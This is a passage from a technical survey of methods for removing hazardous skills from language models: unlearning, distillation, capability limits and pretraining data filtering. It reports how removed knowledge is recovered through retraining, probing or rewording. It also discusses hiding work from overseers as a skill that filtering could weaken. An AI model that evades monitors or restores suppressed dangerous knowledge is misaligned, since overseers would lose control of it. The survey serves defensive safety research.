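One cause of the damage is the choice of retain set. Wikipedia contains little material near the boundary between ordinary virology and weapons work, so the retain loss provides no information about where it lies. Li, Pan and colleagues had collected retain sets closer to the two subjects, but the method worked better without them, because text too similar to the forget set retaught the model the removed knowledge. A developer therefore has to choose between protecting neighbouring subjects and removing the target thoroughly.

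Another cause is the forget loss. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that RMU disturbs activations regardless of which features they contain, so it also damages knowledge that shares features with the target. The paper proposes disturbing only selected features.

The effect of removing virology from a research model depends on the research. A model for AI safety work can probably do without it, but a model for research in general would lose a subject that vaccine researchers need. Li, Pan and colleagues think some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful for attacks, and that a developer could remove it safely.

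They are less hopeful about cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use mostly the same knowledge. Of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions in the longer version of their test, 1,455 concern finding flaws and preparing attacks. Over half of these involve reading assembly code (the low-level instructions a processor runs) or working out what a function does. Engineers who write fast code for training models need the same abilities. Unlearning that lowers scores on these questions could therefore make a research model worse at systems programming. An unchanged score in college computer science, which is largely theory, wouldn't reveal this.

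Li, Pan and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned version of a model and approved users, such as security professionals, the original. A laboratory could do the same with its own research projects, but it would still have to guard the weights of the fully capable model.

Successfully removing facts may also not be enough to remove an ability. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that a model could rebuild a removed ability, such as making a chemical or attacking a system, by combining harmless knowledge that it kept. This is a bigger concern for a strong research model than for Zephyr, because research involves combining knowledge. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, lists both this kind of recombination and the overlap between harmful and useful knowledge as unsolved problems.

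### How much returns after further training

Li, Pan and colleagues tested whether RMU had erased the knowledge or only hidden it, with mixed results. Linear probes trained on half of the questions did only slightly better than chance on the rest. An automated search for a prompt that would bring out the knowledge succeeded on the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps, but failed on the unlearned one after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. They tried this search on only one question from each field. Yet when they applied RMU to Mistral-7B and then trained it further on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. They therefore recommend the method for models that users reach through a company's servers, and say it doesn't protect a model whose weights are public.

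Further training on the forget set could simply have taught the model the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that rules this out. Their standard for removal is that the weights should carry no trace of the answer. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should be no different, apart from random variation. In formal terms:

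I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Nobody can calculate mutual information directly for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining.

Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of facts that it couldn't guess from one another, retrained it on four-fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the other 157. As in Zheng and colleagues' test with invented people, right answers to those 157 questions would show that the model had kept the facts. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, keeping only runs in which the model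 lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain data.

Retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts the model had learned in pretraining, for every unlearning method. Deeb and Roger calculate this by dividing the unlearned model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining. The figure slightly overstates the recovery because both scores include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, the unlearned model would score 52.8% at 88% recovery, and the share of questions answered without guessing would have recovered to about 79% of its original level.

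Their results also suggest that a common way of testing unlearning is too lenient. They taught some models the birth years of invented people through extra fine-tuning, then tried to remove those facts. Removal appeared more robust for these facts than for facts learned in pretraining. Tests built on invented facts, such as the 200 made-up authors mentioned earlier, may therefore make removal look more permanent than it would be for the knowledge that worries developers.

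Removed knowledge can sometimes be recovered without retraining. A forum post, *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models*, reports that removing one direction from a model's activations substantially raised biosecurity scores after RMU and recovered 64% of the loss after another method, while MMLU scores stayed level. The same edit produced no confirmed recovery after gradient difference, though Deeb and Roger restored knowledge removed by that method through retraining.

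Even ordinary benchmark scores may overstate how much a model has forgotten. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that existing benchmarks miss knowledge that comes back when a question is reworded or approaches the subject indirectly. A developer who tests a model only with the wording used in training could conclude that it has forgotten something that a user could still retrieve by rephrasing the question.

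### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues asked whether the problem came from poor unlearning methods or from the weights themselves. As an ideal case, they trained an "oracle" model from the start without the unwanted material. They then fine-tuned a model that did have the skill until its outputs were almost identical to the oracle's on all the data, including the material to forget. When they trained both models on that material for 500 steps, the fine-tuned model regained the skill much faster than the oracle learned it. Matching the outputs of a model that never had the skill therefore wasn't enough to remove it.

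The researchers repeated the exercise with a model that started from random weights and was trained only to copy the oracle's output probabilities. This method is called distillation, and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The distilled model relearned about as slowly as the oracle.

Distillation also worked when the teacher was an unlearned model. The researchers used gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU to remove either Korean or multiplication and division from the small models described above, then distilled the results into fresh models of the same size. The retraining test for Korean used about 8 million tokens, or 0.4% of the original training text. They tried ten learning rates and used the result from the one that restored the most skill. The distilled models regained the skill much more slowly than the unlearned models they were distilled from, and in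 some cases about as slowly as models trained only on filtered data.

The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which don't show the suppressed skill, so it doesn't pick up the traces of the skill left in the teacher's weights. The fine-tuned model, by contrast, started from weights that already contained the skill, and small changes were enough to hide it.

The student copies the teacher's faults along with its abilities. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and distilling it gave weaker protection than distilling the teachers produced by the other two methods.

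Training from random weights costs about as much as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly. Their method, UNDO, shrinks the weights and adds random noise:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, β scales the noise, and α sets the amount of damage and is unrelated to the retain coefficient. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = β = 1 it is a fresh random network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. The damaged model then learns from the unlearned one until it regains 95% of its performance on the retained skills.

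More damage made the removal more durable, but the repair took more compute. For Korean, an α of 0.2 helped, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than the amount of shrinking. At the strongest settings, UNDO resisted retraining as well as a model pretrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it.

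The evidence is weaker for a more realistic model. Applying UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25 and no noise, made the removal of WMDP knowledge more resistant to seven retraining set-ups. But it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and several other methods reached a similar balance between general ability and resistance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. Nobody has shown whether a full-length repair would remove a complex skill from a model of that size or larger without lasting damage.

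A laboratory that already plans to distil a research model from a larger one would need little extra compute to unlearn the skill in the larger model first. For anyone else, distillation would take most of the compute of a second pretraining run, which is a lot to use to remove one skill. Even a fully distilled model can learn the skill with enough training, just as a model that never had it could.

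### Small edits and temporary limits

Two proposals from January 2026 aim to remove or restrict an ability without retraining the whole model. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, train a small LoRA correction, of rank 2, that makes a model unable to tell right answers from wrong ones on a chosen task. The main loss for each question is:

L = ln p(right answer) − ln p(wrong answer)

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.15, the loss is ln(0.6/0.15) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The goal is a loss of zero, where the two answers are equally likely. As the paper defines it, however, the loss keeps falling below zero if the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. Training therefore has to stop near zero, because a model that reliably gives higher probability to wrong answers would still encode the right ones. A further term penalises any effect of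 the correction on ordinary text.

Fu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with five target tasks: translation, common sense, identifying the indirect object in a sentence, moral reasoning and analogies. To check for side effects, they measured how well the model predicted Wikipedia text and answered about 50 questions from each of 24 tasks. They report that the method removed the target abilities and preserved the others better than eight existing ways of locating abilities in a network. But each task had only 200 to 400 examples, a tenth of them for testing, so each removal score rests on 20 to 40 questions. They didn't test the effect of retraining, and deleting the correction would restore the parent model exactly.

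SCALPEL may be more useful for predicting which skills would be lost together. It compares the corrections learned for different tasks, on the reasoning that tasks with similar corrections share parts of the network. A developer could train one correction for finding software flaws and another for debugging, and compare them before choosing what to remove. Fu and colleagues haven't tested whether the similarity predicts damage to other skills when the skills are as complex as these.

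Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, borrow an idea from computer security, where each user gets only the access a task requires. They split each chosen weight matrix into a sum of simple components and let the operator decide, for each request, how many to use:

W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

Each component pairs a column of numbers, B, with a row, A, and g sets how many components the model uses. A low g limits the computations the model can perform, and the maximum g restores its original behaviour. At each step, training uses all the components once and a random smaller number once, so that the model still works when the operator lowers g. In use, one program examines the request and another sets g before the model runs. Rauba and colleagues report that across several models, datasets and rules for setting g, they could suppress chosen abilities with limited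 loss elsewhere.

However, g controls how many components are kept, not which subject is removed. The components start in order of size, so lowering g at first removes the smallest, and a dangerous skill that depends on the same large components as general ability would survive. Targeting one skill requires choosing which layers to restrict, and works only if that skill relies on those layers more than other skills do.

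Limits of this kind suit a laboratory that runs the research model on its own machines and wants to allow its full use for approved projects. They work only if the program that examines requests recognises the dangerous ones. They also leave every ability in the stored weights, as Anthropic's switch from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 does.

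## Keeping a skill out during pretraining

A developer who controls pretraining can filter out the text that teaches a skill, or confine what the model learns from that text to weights that the developer can delete later. Models trained in these ways usually relearn the missing subject much more slowly than models that went through unlearning. The experiments mostly cover bodies of knowledge, such as virology or medicine, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They give little reason to think that a filter could remove the general coding and reasoning ability that hacking depends on.

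### Filtering whole documents

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on all the data, and the others on data with most of the text on dangerous biology removed.

The filter can work in two stages. The first stage searched every training document for key terms that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology papers, the forget set for the biosecurity part of WMDP. About 92% of the documents passed. In the second stage, a small classifier checked whether the rest were about the target subject. Because the word search cleared most of the data, the classifier needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The strongest version of the filter skips the classifier and drops every document that fails the word search, which removed 8.4% of the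 pretraining documents. The models trained on filtered data went through it slightly more than once, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. The researchers stopped training once the models could reach about 50%, so a raw score would have shown little about the models' knowledge of biology, and they used two stricter tests instead. For one, they kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. For the other, they hid the list of options on 1,076 questions and compared the probability the model gave to each answer.

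When the options were hidden, the filtered models scored at chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains small corrections to make the model's activations on hazardous text point at right angles to their original direction. The researchers found no loss from filtering on tests of common sense and text comprehension, or on the MMLU subjects outside biology.

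Filtering had a clearer advantage under further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for two passes over the WMDP biology papers, which came to 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breaking. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' biology scores.

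The barrier is low in absolute terms. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since making the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000. They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding biology papers that a language model had rewritten with errors. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned enough vocabulary from the false papers to exploit clues in the questions.

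Filters also discard harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were target documents.

### Filtering single tokens

A filter can waste less data by removing individual tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' ability in biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

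Medical text is scattered across these pages. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, but only 37% were more than a tenth medical tokens. A document filter has to either remove a whole page because of a few medical sentences or keep those sentences. Rathi and Radford's filter flagged 18% of the documents, and only half of the tokens in them were medical. If those documents were of average length, the filter removed non-medical text equal to about 9% of the data.

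Nobody has a large supply of text with a label on every token, so Rathi and Radford made their own:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an existing Google model. A language model described each of its roughly 16,000 features, and the researchers kept 600 with reliable descriptions that concerned medicine.
2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were far more active on it than usual (four standard deviations above the mean).
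3. They marked a neighbouring token if at least one of the features was active on it at all, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This step catches a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", where a keyword search would catch only "catheter".
4. They trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of these tokens and used it to label the pretraining data, since running the 9-billion-parameter model on everything would cost too much.

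The classifier reads the text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether it refers to a disease or a computer program.

Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of dropping the medical tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads them as context, but its predictions of them don't count toward the training loss. In removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token. Using models with 521 million parameters, they varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering always had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering.

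To compare models of different sizes, they asked how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly. The loss of an ordinary model falls with training computation C roughly as:

L = a × C^(−α)

If L_f is the filtered model's loss on medical text and L_b is the loss of an ordinary model trained with the same computation, then:

slowdown = (L_f / L_b)^(1/α)

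A very large slowdown can come from a much smaller difference in loss. If α is 0.1, a loss 10% higher means a slowdown of 2.6 times, and a loss 2.4 times as high means one of about 6,300 times.

In the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times for document filtering and over 7,000 times for token removal. Training computation in these experiments grows with the square of the model's size, so an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less computation would have about 22 million parameters. The smallest model Rathi and Radford trained had 61 million, so the exact factor probably depends on extrapolating the curve below that size.

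The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology and about as well on other subjects. Their open-ended answers to medical questions were correct much less often, by a factor that the paper gives as 10 in one place and 20 in another.

Token filtering also made medical skill harder to restore when the researchers fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text. To match an unfiltered model, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much of this text as a model treated with RMU. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, probably because many medical passages had stayed in its training documents.

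A developer has to filter from the start of training, because delaying the filter until 40% of the way through made it roughly ten times less effective. An imprecise classifier can still work if the developer sets it to remove anything doubtful, but this discards more harmless text, and the model needs more training to make up for the loss.

### Whether the advantage lasts in larger models

Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend for document filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model gains most of its skill on any subject from learning language in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model's further gains come increasingly from text on the subject itself, which filtering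 removes.

This trend is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. In Rathi and Radford's results, the filtered models' medical loss still fell as they grew, only more slowly, so a very large filtered model could know more medicine than a small unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues share this worry, citing research on deliberately planted training data that found the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. A larger model trained on more data would then need a more accurate filter. None of the filtering experiments here went beyond 6.9 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the trend holds for the largest models.

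### Confining a subject to a few weights

Selective gradient masking, the method that Shilov and colleagues propose, keeps the unwanted text in the data but steers its effect into a small part of the network. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In a model of 254 million parameters, Shilov and colleagues reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which process each token.
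2. A classifier sorts the data into text that is clearly on the subject, text that clearly isn't, and unlabelled text.
3. On text about the subject, the whole network makes the predictions, and the program calculates the gradient for every weight. It then sets the gradient to zero for all the ordinary weights, so only the reserved weights change.
4. On text that clearly isn't about the subject, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
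5. On unlabelled text, all the weights train as usual.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

This can compensate for a classifier's mistakes. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, further text on it tends to change them more, even if the classifier missed it. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring gradients with all masking turned off, and found that text about the subject mainly updated the reserved weights. However, the ordinary weights received updates of similar size from text on the subject and from other text, so gradient size doesn't fully explain why so little of the subject ends up in the ordinary weights.

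They measured how much does end up there with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the two:

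leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A data filter has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

In the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from the 254-million-parameter model, which they trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking with a weak filter, which drops biology articles, and a strict one, which also drops articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

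| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The filters have negative penalties on other subjects because the models spent the saved computation on more text about them. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter, but it harmed neighbouring subjects much more than the weak filter did. On everything else, it also wasted about 5% of the computation (6% elsewhere in the paper).

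The models trained with masking and with the strict filter each needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match the unfiltered model, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 13 million for a model treated with RMU. The biology articles in the original training data contained about 137 million tokens, so relearning took about two-thirds as much biology text, which is close to learning the subject from scratch.

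A developer could keep a second version of the model with the reserved weights in place, for users who need the subject. With full masking, that version learned biology poorly, with a compute penalty of 85%. Letting biology text update some of the shared weights greatly improved its biology and still allowed strong removal afterwards.

All of these results are measurements of loss. The models were too small for a test such as WMDP to give meaningful scores, so the experiments don't show how the removal would affect a dangerous skill.

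### Removable modules for several subjects

Roland and colleagues extend the idea to several subjects at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer of a language model contains a block that processes every token separately. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output is the sum of the core and whichever modules are switched on:

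output = core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

Here h is the input to the block, E₁ and E₂ are modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

In the main experiment, text on a sensitive subject always ran through the core and that subject's module. It always updated the module, but it updated the core and other shared weights only about half of the time. Updating the shared weights more often would make the model better at the subject, but the model would also retain more knowledge of the subject when the module is off. General text always ran through the core. About a fifth of the time it also ran through a random module, so that the core would learn to work with or without one.

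Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They compared it with five models trained separately on filtered data, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one of the added subjects. With a single training run, the GRAM model roughly matched the filtered models on general text, the subjects it was meant to keep and those it was meant to lose. Its four modules can be combined in 16 ways, and the model was as good at virology with all four switched on as with the virology module alone.

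It had a larger advantage over filtering when labels were missing. With labels on only half the data, the model with its modules off predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training, while the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model after 85%. A model at 60% has still learned a good deal, although some of that is general language. When children's stories were filtered perfectly by theme, a model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still reached 65% on them.

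A simpler method did about as well when all the data had labels. The researchers trained a model on the general text alone, then trained a separate LoRA correction for each subject. However, using several corrections together made the model worse, and when half the labels were missing, the method removed no more than filtering did.

There is less evidence that GRAM resists retraining than there is for filtering. Roland and colleagues retrained on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. They also didn't test instruction tuning or RL, either of which could weaken the separation between modules.

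| Method | Training cost | Sensitive text that the classifier misses | Main cost to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Under 1% extra for a two-stage filter, but one full run for each version | The model learns from it normally | Loses harmless text in the dropped documents |
| Token filtering | A small extra cost to label tokens, and one full run for each version | The model learns from it normally | Slight loss in the closest subjects |
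| Selective gradient masking | About 5% extra for the same general ability | 0.5% to 2% leaked in a 64-million-parameter model | Larger loss in neighbouring subjects than a weak filter |
| GRAM | About the same as one ordinary run for all versions | Removal weakens, but less than with filtering | Close to filtering in most tests |

### Separable knowledge and general skill

Whether these methods could produce a research model that is weak at dangerous tasks depends on how each dangerous skill arises from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents. Filtering has worked less well on broad tendencies. For example, models trained without toxic text have sometimes been worse than ordinary models at resisting harmful prompts.

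The table applies this distinction to four dangerous skills. The entries are judgements, because the experiments tested only removing text on some of these subjects.

| Dangerous skill | Text a filter could remove | Ability that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a biological agent | Papers on particular pathogens and laboratory methods | Designing experiments, interpreting data, combining findings |
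| Nuclear weapons work | Specialist papers on nuclear physics | General physics, engineering and simulation |
| Exploiting software flaws | Descriptions of attacks and working exploit code | Reading code, debugging, carrying out long plans |
| Hiding work from an overseer | Papers on monitoring and on tests for deception | Planning, predicting what a reader will notice |

Biology is the most promising case, because the details of dangerous viruses are concentrated in a small part of the data. As with unlearning, a general research model would lose more from filtering than a model for AI safety work. Token filtering would reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

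Software exploitation is much harder to separate. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on security, while ordinary code stayed in the general data. Switching the module off made the model worse at predicting such papers, but nobody tested whether it could still find a flaw in a program. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects text about a subject, which may differ from the text that teaches the skill. For example, a discussion of why a program crashes may teach a model to find flaws without ever mentioning security. Removing all such text would make the model worse at debugging. Cyber skill also rose in Claude models without deliberate cyber training, which suggests that other training can teach it.

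A filter might still weaken the narrower step of turning a flaw into a working attack, since exploit code and descriptions of attack techniques are more distinct from other text. The model might rebuild some of the missing skill from other knowledge, as after unlearning. These four studies didn't measure how much, because they tested models with questions, short answers and text prediction, not by asking them to carry out attacks.

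The last row of the table conflicts directly with the goal of building a model to do AI safety research. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about monitoring and tests for misbehaviour, so that a model with bad aims would know less about avoiding detection. But a safety researcher has to know how those monitors and tests work. A laboratory could put this knowledge in a removable module, but it would have to switch the module on for safety research, where the model most needs watching.

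### When the missing text comes back in the prompt

Filtering pretraining data limits what a model learns in pretraining, but a model used for research also learns from what it reads while working. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this by disrupting how the model processes the text, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. But no combination withstood fine-tuning on biology papers followed by questions with the abstract supplied. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be weak against information supplied in the prompt.

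O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool may add little danger if a person could find the same text by searching. That argument is strongest for looking up facts and weaker for a research model, which has to do something new with what it reads. Circuit breaking would stop such a model from using papers on the protected subject even for legitimate work, so it isn't an easy answer either.

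A laboratory that runs the model on its own machines can limit what the model reads and monitor what it writes. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving a filtered model access to databases of sensitive knowledge only when it works for trusted users. The laboratory would also have to control web search, since an open search tool could return much of the filtered text. Rathi and Radford expect that a model without the knowledge would write out more of its reasoning on a dangerous task, which would give a monitor more evidence to act on.
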